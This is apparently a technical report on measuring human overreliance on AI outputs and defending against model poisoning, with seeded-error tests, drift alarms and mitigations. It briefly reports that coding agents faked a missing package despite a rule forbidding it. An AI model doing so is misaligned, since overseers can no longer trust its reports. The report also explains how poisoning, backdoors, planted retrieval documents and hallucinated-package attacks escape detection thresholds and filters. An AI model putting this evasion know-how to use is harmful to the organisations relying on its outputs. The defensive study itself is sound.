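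Judging by the available counts, low-effort manipulation seems fairly common where outsiders such as spammers, job applicants and companies seeking recommendations supply the input and benefit from the result. There is much less public evidence that attackers corrupt training data, and less still that they do so to destroy confidence. An average across all models would therefore be a poor estimate of most owners' risk. As Raff and colleagues point out, a model that a company uses only internally is a less likely target than one that screens customers for fraud.

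## Measuring reliance and integrity in a working system

An organisation can find out how often its staff accept wrong outputs by giving them outputs it already knows to be right or wrong. It can test its software the same way, and test the model by asking it the same questions every month.

### Measures of reliance

An organisation can measure overreliance by the share of detectable errors that its reviewers accept, and under-reliance by the share of correct outputs that they reject. It needs both rates, because a reviewer can get a perfect score on the first by rejecting everything and on the second by accepting everything.

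Neither rate shows what the advice changed, since someone who accepts a wrong answer might have given the same answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking for an answer before the advice and another one after it. They then calculate two measures:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

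relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose an insurance assessor approves or refuses 100 claims, sees a model's recommendation for each, and decides again. On 30 claims the assessor is wrong at first and the model is right. The assessor switches on 21 of them, so relative AI reliance is 70%. On 20 claims the assessor is right at first and the model is wrong. The assessor keeps the original decision on 12 of them, so relative self-reliance is 60%. On the other 50, the assessor and the model agree at first. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgement.

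That omission makes sense in psychology but leaves a gap when measuring security. If the assessor and a compromised model both approve a fraudulent claim, the company pays it, and neither measure counts the mistake. The plain acceptance rate is the better measure of exposure to attack, while relative self-reliance shows how often people keep a right answer when the model disagrees. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues where 67% of students gave up a right answer, relative self-reliance was 33%.

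Asking people for a first answer also doubles part of the work, which is impractical for a task such as writing a 300-line program. It may change the result too, because people who have already thought about a problem can more easily notice bad advice. The two measures therefore suit short decisions in a trial better than everyday work.

### Why agreement rates and questionnaires are not enough

Many studies report how often people agree with an AI or switch to its answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found each rate in eight of them. Neither rate accounts for whether the advice was right, so both are as ambiguous as the 93% approval rate for Claude Code.

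Trust questionnaires measure an attitude, which can stay the same while behaviour changes. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model. Half also saw an explanation showing which words had influenced the model. Average trust was almost the same without explanations (4.45 out of 7) and with them (4.40). But relative AI reliance was 30% without explanations and 39% with them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 72% without them and 69% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance on an AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it.

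Trust scores are especially weak evidence when someone is manipulating them. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) designed the trust miscalibration gap in *When AI Persuades* to detect such manipulation, but it is also calculated from ratings, not actions. Satisfaction is no better as evidence. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people enjoyed searching with a language model more than with a conventional search tool, even when they made less accurate decisions. They suggest recording what people do, such as whether they open a source or revise an answer.

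Combining the two kinds of error into one score can also hide the error an attacker exploits. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the gain came from following correct advice more often. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off, in which example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance.

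### A seeded-error test

A seeded-error test can run during ordinary work because reviewers don't have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Suppose a team reviews 200 outputs, and the organisation already knows that 40 are wrong and 160 are right. The reviewers accept 14 of the wrong outputs (35%) and reject 16 of the right ones (10%).

The reviewers' overall acceptance rate is 79%. If they accepted the same share at random, they would let through about 32 of the 40 errors instead of 14.

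The 35% miss rate is an estimate from only 40 seeds, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 50%. Narrowing the margin to ten percentage points either way takes about 90 seeds, and narrowing it to five takes about 350. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 35% to 20% after a training course, an organisation needs about 140 seeds before the course and another 140 after it. These figures assume that the seeds are independent. If a few reviewers handled most of them, or many seeds contained the same mistake, the true margin would be wider.

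Results for individuals are much less certain. If eight people share the 40 seeds equally, each sees five, and someone who accepts 35% of errors in the long run has a 12% chance of catching all five. A manager who used these results to reward that person and send a colleague for retraining would mostly be responding to luck.

An average can also hide a weakness against attacks. Suppose half of the 40 seeds were ordinary errors, such as a wrong date, and half were simulated attacks, such as a lookalike package with a plausible history. If reviewers accepted 2 of the ordinary errors and 12 of the simulated attacks, the total would still be 14, but the acceptance rates would be 10% for ordinary errors and 60% for simulated attacks. The rate for simulated attacks is the one to use when calculating whether checks protect against an attacker.

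### What airports have learned

Airports have run seeded tests for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately reveals that the item was fake, and the screener examines the bag again without it. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a set level.

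*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport to find how many images it takes to separate good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. It should be at least 0.7 for a rough indication and 0.8 if the result has consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images per screener. The airport added false items to about 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to screen roughly 7,400 bags to see that many.

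The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through in their luggage. Screeners who scored higher on projected images caught more of the real items. But screeners caught a smaller share of real items than of projected ones, so a 90% score does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons. A seeded test of AI outputs is likewise better for comparing teams, or the same team over time, than for estimating the true rate of missed attacks.

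One reason for the gap may be that projected images can look false. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. About a third had a visible flaw, such as a gun that passed through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images in which the software placed the item among loose objects in a tray, but only 8% of those in which it placed the item in a bag. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws may improve their scores without getting better at finding weapons.

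Familiarity has a similar effect. At Buser and colleagues' airport, average scores rose over the four years, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled from 93 to 189 because many screeners were near the top of the scale. The screeners may have become more skilled, but they may also have recognised old images, since the airport replaced as little as 10% of them each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

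Reviewers of AI outputs could learn the same kind of pattern. If one model writes every seed from one prompt, the planted errors may share a tone or always appear in the last paragraph. Real errors from the organisation's own records make better seeds. Someone outside the team can test the seeds by trying to tell them apart from genuine errors. If they succeed well above chance, the seeds need more work.

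Seeded errors should also be rare, because people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. If reviewers normally see one error in 50 outputs, a test with one in five will probably overstate how well they catch errors. But at one in 50, a test with 40 seeded errors requires 2,000 outputs, so a realistic test may take months.

### Running the test without causing harm

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a similar exercise for AI in general. An investigator secretly makes an assistant give bad advice, either by editing its answers or by instructing it to mislead, and checks whether the user follows it. They compare this to the fake phishing emails that companies send their staff. An unannounced drill during real work gives the most realistic result but is the most dangerous. Hunter and colleagues would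 allow only live drills that the investigator can stop before they do harm, and would confine drills for settings such as nuclear command to a training environment.

In an office, the software can hold each seeded output after the reviewer's decision and replace it with the correct version before anything acts on it. The organisation needs a list of every seed, kept where reviewers cannot see it, and a final count to confirm that none has been released. It also has to keep seeds out of retraining data, stored memory and shared documents. Otherwise it could poison its own model by treating a false invoice that a reviewer approved during a test as an example of a good one.

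Deceiving staff can cause harm even if every seed is removed. Hunter and colleagues warn that employees may become anxious, reject too much good advice, or switch to outside AI tools that nobody monitors. They recommend explaining each drill afterwards and starting with a simple warning for people who fail. Telling staff that tests will happen, but not when, seems a reasonable compromise. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew about the projected images, and their scores still predicted covert test results.

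### Following a false output through the software

Where programs act on a model's output, the tester inserts a false output and records which stage stops it. Replacing the model's answer directly is better than trying to trick the model into giving a false one. A model that resists current tricks may fail against later ones, and the test is meant to show what happens when it does.

Suppose testers insert 100 false statements that a customer has returned a parcel into a copy of a company's refund system, with these results:

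| Stage | False statements reaching it | Stopped there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format check | 100 | 5 |
| Comparison with warehouse records | 95 | 76 |
| Limit on the size of a refund | 19 | 4 |
| Approval by an employee | 15 | 6 |
| Payment | 9 | – |

Nine false refunds go through, and most of the protection comes from the warehouse records. The testers should then switch off the comparison with those records and repeat the test, to see what would happen if an attacker corrupted them. The employee might stop more false refunds, or might approve nearly all of them, assuming the system had already checked.

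AppSec Labs, a security testing company, has a similar protocol. In its test AI-OUT-05, the tester lists the decisions that depend on a model's answers, tries to get the model to give a confident wrong answer, and tracks what the product does with that answer. The system fails if an important decision rests on an answer that is never checked against a reliable source. Another test, AI-OUT-03, follows outputs into tickets, records, notifications and logs, where a second program may trust them because they came from inside the company. Both tests are manual and need a copy of the system where mistakes do no damage.

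Tracing an output through several agents also requires detailed records. OWASP's *Input threats* suggests logging each tool call and whether a human approved it, the source of everything an agent writes to memory, and an identifier that links the steps of a task. With this log, testers can find a false statement, such as a wrong account number in an assistant's notes, that got past every stage but has not yet caused an action.

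### Tests called "overreliance"

Other tests with similar names measure different things. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has 32 tests, including AITG-APP-13, "Testing for Over-Reliance on AI". According to *owasp-ai-testing*, mastepanoski's third-party summary for AI agents, the tester looks for signs of uncertainty in the interface, warnings about the AI's limitations, prompts to verify important answers and a human review step. The summary gives the wrong number of tests for the guide, so it may be inexact about this test too. If it is right, a product with a disclaimer and an approval button could pass even though its users approve everything. Such a review can find missing safeguards, but checking whether safeguards work requires a test with users.

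Promptfoo's *Overreliance Plugin*, part of a tool for testing language models, measures how readily a model relies on what its user says. It sends the model a question based on a false assumption, such as a dangerous belief about health, and grades whether the model notices and corrects the mistake. The test is useful for a refund chatbot that might repeat a customer's false claim, but a model could correct every false assumption and still invent package names that developers install without checking. A buyer who sees "overreliance: passed" in a test report should therefore ask whether the test measured the model's reliance on users or users' reliance on the model.

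### Testing for erosion

The basic test for erosion is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which the owner runs on a schedule and after every update. If the owner drew 1,000 new questions each week, chance could move a 10% error rate by almost two points either way. Reusing the same questions removes most of that variation. The questions have to stay private, because a model trained on them will score well even if it has degraded, and an attacker who knows them can avoid damaging those answers. The test should cover the system's documents and stored memory as well as the model.

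The owner should break the results down by subgroup. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions concern one supplier, and an attack cuts accuracy on them from 90% to 50%. That adds eight errors, so overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.2%. The owner should also count missed threats and false alarms separately, because in the experiment by Dolejš and colleagues a poisoned malware scanner missed more malware while flagging fewer harmless files. If the owner checks 100 subgroups, each with a 5% chance of looking suspicious when nothing is wrong, about five will do so per run. The owner should therefore retest any suspicious subgroup with more questions on that subject.

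To detect a slow decline, the owner can add up small losses over time with a cumulative-sum alarm. Each week, the owner takes the error rate, subtracts the normal rate and a small allowance for chance, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it returns to zero. In this example the normal error rate is 10%, the allowance is one point, and the alarm sounds when the total passes 5:

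| Week | Error rate | Change to the total | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.4% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.6% | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 12.1% | +1.1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 11.8% | +0.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 12.5% | +1.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 12.3% | +1.3 | 5.3 (alarm) |

An alarm set to trigger when a single week's error rate reached 13% would not have gone off at any point. A smaller allowance or a lower limit would detect the decline sooner but cause more false alarms, so the owner should first test the settings on records from a period without known problems.

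To find the cause of a drop in performance, the owner can test the current model and an archived version on the fixed questions and on a sample of recent real inputs with checked answers. If only the current version does badly on the fixed questions, the model has changed. If both versions do well on the fixed questions but badly on the recent inputs, the inputs have changed, either through ordinary drift or because someone is sending hostile inputs.

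Comparing the versions question by question also gives more information than comparing their total scores. Suppose that, on a test of 1,000 questions, the current version gets 40 wrong that the old one got right, and 15 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 2.5 percentage points, but if the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 1,000 comparisons. The archive should include the old documents, memory and settings as well as the model. If a supplier runs the model and may withdraw old versions, the owner can at least keep the old answers.

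Unlike these tests, repeated seeded-error tests can measure reviewers' confidence in the model. If reviewers go from rejecting 10% of correct outputs to rejecting 25% while the model's scores stay level, the organisation is losing the benefit of a model that still works.

### Attacks that escape the tests

An attacker can avoid detection by staying within the allowance. In the example above, an attack that held the error rate at 10.9% would never set off the alarm, except by chance. An attack that worsens steadily is easier to catch. If the error rate rose by 0.2 points a week, the alarm would sound in week 12, at 12.4%. It would not sound if the owner reset the baseline to each retrained model's score. Twenty updates that each raised the error rate by half a point would then add ten points in total, though no single update would look serious. The baseline should therefore stay fixed until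 someone has a documented reason to change it. Even a fixed baseline does not help if the attack began before the owner recorded that baseline, because the archived model is then corrupted too.

Targeted attacks are harder to find. If an attack affects one input in 10,000, a random set of 1,000 questions has only about a 10% chance of including an affected input, and one extra error would not stand out. A backdoor has no effect unless a question contains its trigger, so a backdoored detector can still score almost perfectly, as Ariffin and colleagues found. The owner can add questions about things an attacker would want to change, such as bank details, recommended packages and security settings. These make it easier to detect an attack with an obvious goal, but the owner cannot write a question for a trigger that only the attacker knows.

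## Countermeasures that have been tested

Researchers have tested measures aimed at users most thoroughly, usually in randomized experiments. The evidence is strongest for having people form their own view before they see the model's, and weakest for the general warnings that many chatbots display. Software checks have had fewer direct tests, although some block false outputs even when no one notices them. Defences against the erosion of model integrity have the least evidence, and a patient attacker got around one of them in an experiment.

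Measures aimed at users can also make them reject correct outputs, which adds to the work that must be redone, one of the harms MITRE lists for eroding model integrity.

### Forming a view before seeing the advice

"Cognitive forcing" means arranging a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Medicine and aviation used checklists and deliberate pauses to do this long before chatbots. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested it on people using an AI's suggestions to make decisions about nutrition. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), it reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. Stricter versions led to better decisions, but people found them less pleasant to use.

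The simplest version asks people for their own answer before they see the AI's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a later randomised experiment, found that trainee teachers who did this were less susceptible to bad AI recommendations. The experiment measured whether a teacher's final choice matched the AI's. A teacher who rejected a bad recommendation might still have chosen a different wrong plan, so decisions may have improved less than resistance to bad advice.

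Hiding the model's answer altogether is a stricter countermeasure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, the kind an organisation would pass to a person. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the model's top two answers made them much more accurate on the questions it got right, but gave no meaningful gain on the questions it got wrong, where they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers.

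Showing people the steps behind the advice has had less consistent results. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), the steps helped mainly on hard tasks where the advice was misleading. Participants became less confident after checking the advice, which might also make them less likely to use good advice.

All of these methods take up reviewers' time. They also leave much of the problem unsolved, because people who have committed to an answer often still abandon it for a wrong one.

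### Disclaimers, highlighting and implied answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three changes to the same advice and measured their effects on both kinds of error. The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. They received good and bad advice at random and could earn a small bonus for accuracy.

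One group saw the advice unchanged, and another saw it with a one-sentence reminder to verify the information. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The last group saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own. Switching from one wrong answer to another counts as following wrong advice.

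| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Advice that only implied the answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced how often participants followed wrong advice. Participants also appeared to use right advice less, but that drop was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two columns. That result is fragile because the researchers made 36 such comparisons, and about two would look significant by chance alone. The disclaimer did not significantly improve this ratio on the jar task, and none of the three measures significantly changed final accuracy on either task.

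Whether a measure with mixed effects is worth using depends on r, the share of disagreements in which the model is right. Highlighting reduced the following of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and the following of right advice by 14. If those estimates are accurate, it produces more good decisions only when

18 × (1 − r) > 14 × r

which means that r must be below 56%. For implied answers, the limit is 70%. Few organisations would keep a model that was wrong in 44% of its disagreements with staff, so highlighting would usually do more harm than good. The result changes if wrong outputs are much more expensive. If following wrong advice costs 100 times as much as rejecting right advice, highlighting pays whenever the model is wrong in more than about 0.8% of disagreements.

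That calculation assumes that highlighting also exposes hostile outputs, but highlighting may miss the ones that matter most. Attackers gain the most from registering invented package names that a model produces every time. The model probably assigns such a name a high probability, so the name would appear without a highlight.

Bo and colleagues also found that people spent significantly longer on advice that was highlighted or only implied the answer. On the jar questions, the implied-answer group took nearly twice as long over the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who saw it unchanged. Many in the implied-answer group ignored the advice. The share who moved at all towards bad estimates fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good ones also fell, from 91% to 67%. People who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and said it gave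 them less confidence.

### General and specific warnings

The disclaimer had modest success, but a warning made little difference in a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. In the trial, 186 medical students were each given three cases with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, they saw an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it.

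The title overstates the evidence. The confidence interval is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from roughly 8% to 32% with the warning. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so the trial could measure students' willingness to take advice but not whether they accepted wrong advice. The students gave the advice about half the weight that people gave it in similar earlier research, which left little room for a warning to reduce it further. There was more room for a reduction in the law school experiment, where participants followed more than half of the wrong advice.

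Bo and colleagues tested their warning on four questions and acknowledge that people may learn to ignore even a successful warning if they see it every day. Participants could follow the warning only by thinking harder, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources.

Specific warnings look more promising than general ones. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues describe general warnings as having the weakest and most mixed effects, while descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect errors and rely on it appropriately in three kinds of task. A company could apply this by telling developers that its assistant invents package names for recently released software, but it would have to know its model's weaknesses and keep the description up to date. An attacker who can create new errors could still choose a subject the warning doesn't cover.

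In an experiment in the same review, drawing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements. An organisation that used this measure would get less value from the model and no protection against false statements.

### Sources, explanations and training

In the research Blanchard and colleagues review, people relied less on incorrect AI answers that came with sources, but explanations alone made them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. The reviewers suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete. A source helps with checking only if the reader opens it and an attacker did not write it.

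*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students early in their training. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the accuracy of the students' diagnoses, but correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

Training people about AI does not fully protect them from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. Some doctors were given error-free suggestions, while others were given suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% consulted it, and the group with flawed suggestions did significantly worse than the other group. Because every doctor had taken the course,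 the trial could not test whether it reduced the harm from the errors.

Changing the rewards for being right may work better than teaching people about errors. Holstein and colleagues designed a reward scheme that significantly reduced overreliance among 180 participants. Employers could try something similar, but rewarding staff only for catching errors would encourage them to reject good outputs too.

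### A model that sometimes gives no advice

A model can also abstain, giving no answer when one is unlikely to be useful. Withholding a wrong answer prevents people from accepting it, but frequent abstention might make them trust the remaining answers less.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested abstention on 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. One group received advice every time. The other was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers then measured how often people changed their answer to match the AI's on the last two decisions.

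Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance of advice was 53.3% with abstention and 38.2% without it. Among the rest, it was 68.1% with abstention and 73.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of abstention varied with participants' beliefs about their skill but not with their actual accuracy. Confident participants who received advice every time became less willing to take it, and abstention seems to have prevented that decline.

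The researchers attribute the effect to a lighter mental burden, because people had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement. In their analysis, however, the lighter burden accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points of difference in acceptance.

The AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment shows that abstention can reduce under-reliance among confident users but provides no evidence about overreliance. The same increase in acceptance could help an attacker if the next answer were false. The AI also abstained at random, whereas a real system would be designed to withhold low-confidence answers. A model may repeat a claim from a planted document with high confidence, in which case such a system would not abstain.

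### Checking outputs against an independent source

Software can check a model's output against a record that the model did not produce. The closest thing to a measurement of how well this works comes from Spira and colleagues' work on coding agents. One agent usually gave the right project address when it searched the web and almost never did when it did not search. The agent decided when to search, so the two sets of trials may have differed in other ways, but such differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

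Package names have to be checked against a source that the attacker cannot write to. A public package repository is unsuitable because any name that somebody has registered there will pass the check. An approved package list is safer, since the company reviews each package once and the installer refuses everything else. MITRE recommends restricting software to approved libraries and trusted locations, but its catalogue gives no test results for this. A strictly enforced list blocks every package name the model invents, including those that attackers have registered, however convincing the model's answer is.

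An approved list slows developers down. If a team asks for ten new packages a week and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take five hours a week. The list also fails when an approved package turns malicious, as the Postmark email tool did after it had gained a following. Approving only a particular version protects against this, but the company must then review each update, including urgent security fixes. The agent must not be able to edit the list, and it needs a way to report that it cannot continue. In Matter's experiments, agents without one often faked the missing package even when a rule prohibited it.

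### Why a second model is a weak check

OWASP's first entry on overreliance recommended comparing several responses to the same prompt and voting to filter out inconsistent ones. This works well against random errors. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of five answers will be wrong only about 6% of the time.

Attackers exploit errors that a model repeats, and voting among that model's answers does not remove them. If a model gives the same invented package name ten times out of ten, that name wins the vote. Voting removes names that appear once and never return, but an attacker could hardly have used those, and it keeps the names worth registering. Asking a different model helps more, since most invented names come from only one model. But even a unanimous vote of the five models that Churilov tested could approve the names that all five invented.

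Planted text can mislead several models at once. If a second model reads the same texts and is as vulnerable as the model in the *PoisonedRAG* experiments, it will contradict the first in only about 10% of the cases where the first is wrong, and in fewer if the two models tend to fail on the same cases. A second model is more useful when it works from different evidence, such as the supplier's contract instead of the email the first model read, though much of the protection then comes from the contract.

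### Retrieval and fine-tuning can let an attacker in

OWASP's 2025 entry on misinformation first recommends retrieval and fine-tuning (training an existing model further on chosen examples) to make a model more accurate. Both can reduce ordinary errors, but they also give an attacker something to poison. OWASP's 2025 list identifies fine-tuning data as a target for poisoning and has a separate entry on the risks of systems that use retrieval.

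Retrieval can lose more money through attacks than it saves by reducing errors. Suppose it lowers a model's error rate from 10% to 4% and an ordinary error costs $500. It then saves an average of $30 per answer. Suppose also that one question in 1,000 concerns something an attacker has planted in the collection, that the attack succeeds 90% of the time, and that each success costs $50,000. Attacks then add an average loss of $45 per answer, so the model is more accurate but more expensive to use. If the owner restricts who can add documents and this makes planted answers ten times rarer, the added loss falls to $4.50 and retrieval is worthwhile again.

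OWASP's wording allows for this, since it recommends retrieving "relevant and verified information from trusted external databases". The benefit therefore depends on someone verifying the information. A collection that includes public web pages or incoming email does not meet that description. Fine-tuning similarly depends on verified data, since Oh and colleagues used fine-tuning to create their poisoned coding assistants.

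### Limiting what an output can do

An owner can also limit the damage a false output causes after everyone has accepted it. This lowers the loss from an error, one factor in whether a check is worthwhile, so it helps even when nobody can detect the error.

If a refund agent may send up to $200 without approval, an attacker who controls its outputs can still steal $50,000 by requesting 250 refunds. A daily limit of $2,000 across all customers would stretch the theft over 25 days and give the company time to notice. Both limits will sometimes delay honest customers, and the company can estimate how often from past refunds before setting them.

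MITRE recommends several limits of this kind for agents. An agent can inherit its user's permissions, so that it cannot open files the user cannot. The owner can also block automatic tool use whenever untrusted data is present, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email would need approval before making a payment. This rule addresses prompt injection directly, but it makes an agent much less convenient for handling strangers' emails.

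MITRE also recommends asking users to confirm an agent's actions. Confirmation is most useful when requests are rare. If a reviewer has two hours a day and an agent takes 500 actions, reviewing them all leaves about 14 seconds for each. If only 20 of the actions are irreversible or expensive, reviewing just those allows six minutes each. The company can let the other 480 go ahead if it keeps a record of them and can undo them.

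Experiments on people suggest that, in those six minutes, reviewers should see the evidence and reach a decision before they see what the agent proposes. Researchers have tested the parts of this arrangement separately, in short tasks, so its effect in a working company is still a reasonable guess.

### Defences against erosion

MITRE links four mitigations to erosion of model integrity (AML.T0031):

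| Mitigation | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model hardening (M0003) | Makes the model more resistant to adversarial inputs | Can cost accuracy and a great deal of computation |
| Ensemble methods (M0006) | Combines several different models | Helps little if all of them learn from the same poisoned data |
| Input restoration (M0010) | Cleans inputs before the model processes them | Cannot correct a false label or a dishonest rating |
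| Adversarial input detection (M0015) | Blocks suspicious inputs | An attacker can look for inputs that pass |

None of the four involves recording where training data came from or removing bad data. MITRE links those measures to its entries on data poisoning and eroded datasets. Erosion can happen through either route, so an owner whose model learns from its users has to read all three entries. MITRE treats an agent's memory separately, and advises controlling what the agent may save, preventing saved notes from acting as instructions, and being able to quarantine and reverse bad memory entries.

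Filtering is the clearest case of a tested defence that an attacker got around. Rubinstein and colleagues attacked a network detector that was retrained each week on traffic its previous version had not flagged. Most of the chaff (junk traffic added to corrupt the training data) in their slow "Boiling Frog" attack got past this filter, because earlier chaff had already shifted what the detector treated as normal. They then built a detector using robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values, and poisoning distorted it much less than the original.

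Kloft and Laskov support limiting each contributor's influence with both a proof and an experiment. An owner could try to keep attackers below the share of traffic they need by capping every account's contribution at the same amount. But with 1,000 honest accounts, an attacker would need only 59 accounts to exceed 5.5%, the lowest threshold Kloft and Laskov calculated, and 180 to exceed 15.2%, the highest. The cap therefore works only if accounts are hard to create in bulk, for instance because each requires a verified business or a long history.

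A limit on shares may not protect models that learn from ratings, because in Hillel and colleagues' experiments the number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. Counting only one rating per account on each subject would force an attacker who needs 100 ratings to control 100 accounts. It would also discard information from the most active honest users.

Delayed retraining gives people time to find bad data before a model learns from it. If moderators correct half of the remaining false labels each week, a four-week delay leaves one in 16 uncorrected. But a spam filter learns nothing about new kinds of spam during those weeks, so the delay works best for subjects that change slowly. This argument rests on arithmetic, and the benefit depends on someone looking for false labels.

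Archived versions of a model let its owner undo an attack, and records of where the training data came from determine how much the owner loses by doing so. If every training example is labeled with its source, an owner who discovers in June that one supplier has sent poisoned data since January can retrain without that supplier's data. Without those labels, the only safe choice may be to return to the December version and lose everything the model has learned since. Staff who began redoing the model's work by hand also need to see test results showing that it has recovered, or the attack will keep costing the company money.

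### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses both problems for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. The article sets no maximum rate of overreliance. A provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with a general warning, the measure with the weakest evidence.

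Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a system continues to learn in use, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. These duties do not apply to most coding assistants and office chatbots, because they are not high-risk systems.

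Under the Act's original timetable, these articles would apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Companies should check the amended timetable before relying on the original dates.

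Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, argues that using language models to build security systems conflicts with good practice and EU obligations, partly because it is hard to trace how the models reached an output. Ludvigsen recommends surrounding them with other systems and, in some situations, not using them at all.

Courts in several jurisdictions have also penalised lawyers for submitting AI-written documents with invented citations, according to Blanchard and colleagues. The judges treated these cases as professional failures to check the work and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse.
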